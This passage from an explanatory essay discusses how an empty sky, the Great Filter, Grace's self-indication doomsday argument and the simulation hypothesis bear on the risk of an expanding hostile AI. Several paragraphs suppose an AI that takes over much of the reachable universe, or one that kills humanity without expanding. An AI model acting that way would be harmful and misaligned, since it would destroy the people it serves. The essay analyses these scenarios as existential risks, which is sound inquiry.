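An empty sky lowers the chance of an expanding hostile AI and the chance of human expansion by the same proportion. It raises the chance that nothing expands, which includes civilisations that are content at home and those that kill themselves in some other way. Someone who thinks self-destruction is the more likely of these two could become less worried about an expanding AI but more worried overall. However, if expanders leave nobody in their path to observe them, an empty sky may be no reason to move away from the first column.

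How strongly an empty sky suggests a filter ahead of us depends on how confident we were that civilisations are common. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites Sandberg and colleagues' suggestion that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. Anyone who accepts this should already have thought it quite likely that civilisations are rare, so an empty sky can't be very strong evidence of such a filter.

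Finding a machine civilisation would be more useful. Wilman and colleagues suggest that if superintelligence requires a major leap beyond present technology, signs of a superintelligence around a star with no signs of life might be evidence for a filter of Garrett's kind, because the machines could have outlasted their makers. But the discovery would also show that at least one such AI was conspicuous enough for us to find.

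### Grace's argument

Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that we have another reason to expect a filter ahead. The argument relies on the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to universes with more observers like us. Suppose that in one universe only a single planet reaches our stage, and its inhabitants go on to expand. In another, 1,000 planets reach our stage and none of them expands. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, under this assumption we should now think the second 1,000 times as likely as the first. The assumption therefore favours universes where reaching our stage is easy and getting further is hard.

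An AI that takes over much of the reachable universe can't be the filter that makes expansion hard, because it has itself got through. *SIA says AI is no big threat* concludes that a big AI explosion in our future is less likely once we consider the size of the filter, and much less likely if we also accept the self-indication assumption.

That is less cheerful than the title suggests, because the same reasoning makes it unlikely that our descendants will settle the galaxy, and many of the things that could prevent them are disasters. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson responded to Grace's argument by drastically raising his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival, and said he was now far more eager to improve our refuges. Grace's conclusion also doesn't rule out an AI that kills us without expanding.

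People who prefer the self-sampling assumption can reject the argument from the start, since they don't favour a universe merely because it contains more observers. Others object to the implications of the self-indication assumption. A reader of *Very Bad News* says that Shulman and Bostrom largely dismissed the conclusion because of what the assumption implies when taken to its logical conclusion.

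The possibility that we live in a computer simulation complicates this argument. Suppose we give a one in a million chance to simulated observers like us outnumbering unsimulated ones by a billion to one. Weighting by the number of observers multiplies that chance by about a billion, so the odds become roughly 1,000 to 1 that we are in a simulation. The programmers might then have chosen the empty sky, and we could learn little from it about how often real civilisations survive. At least one civilisation outside the simulation would also have survived long enough to develop technology far beyond ours and build the computers.
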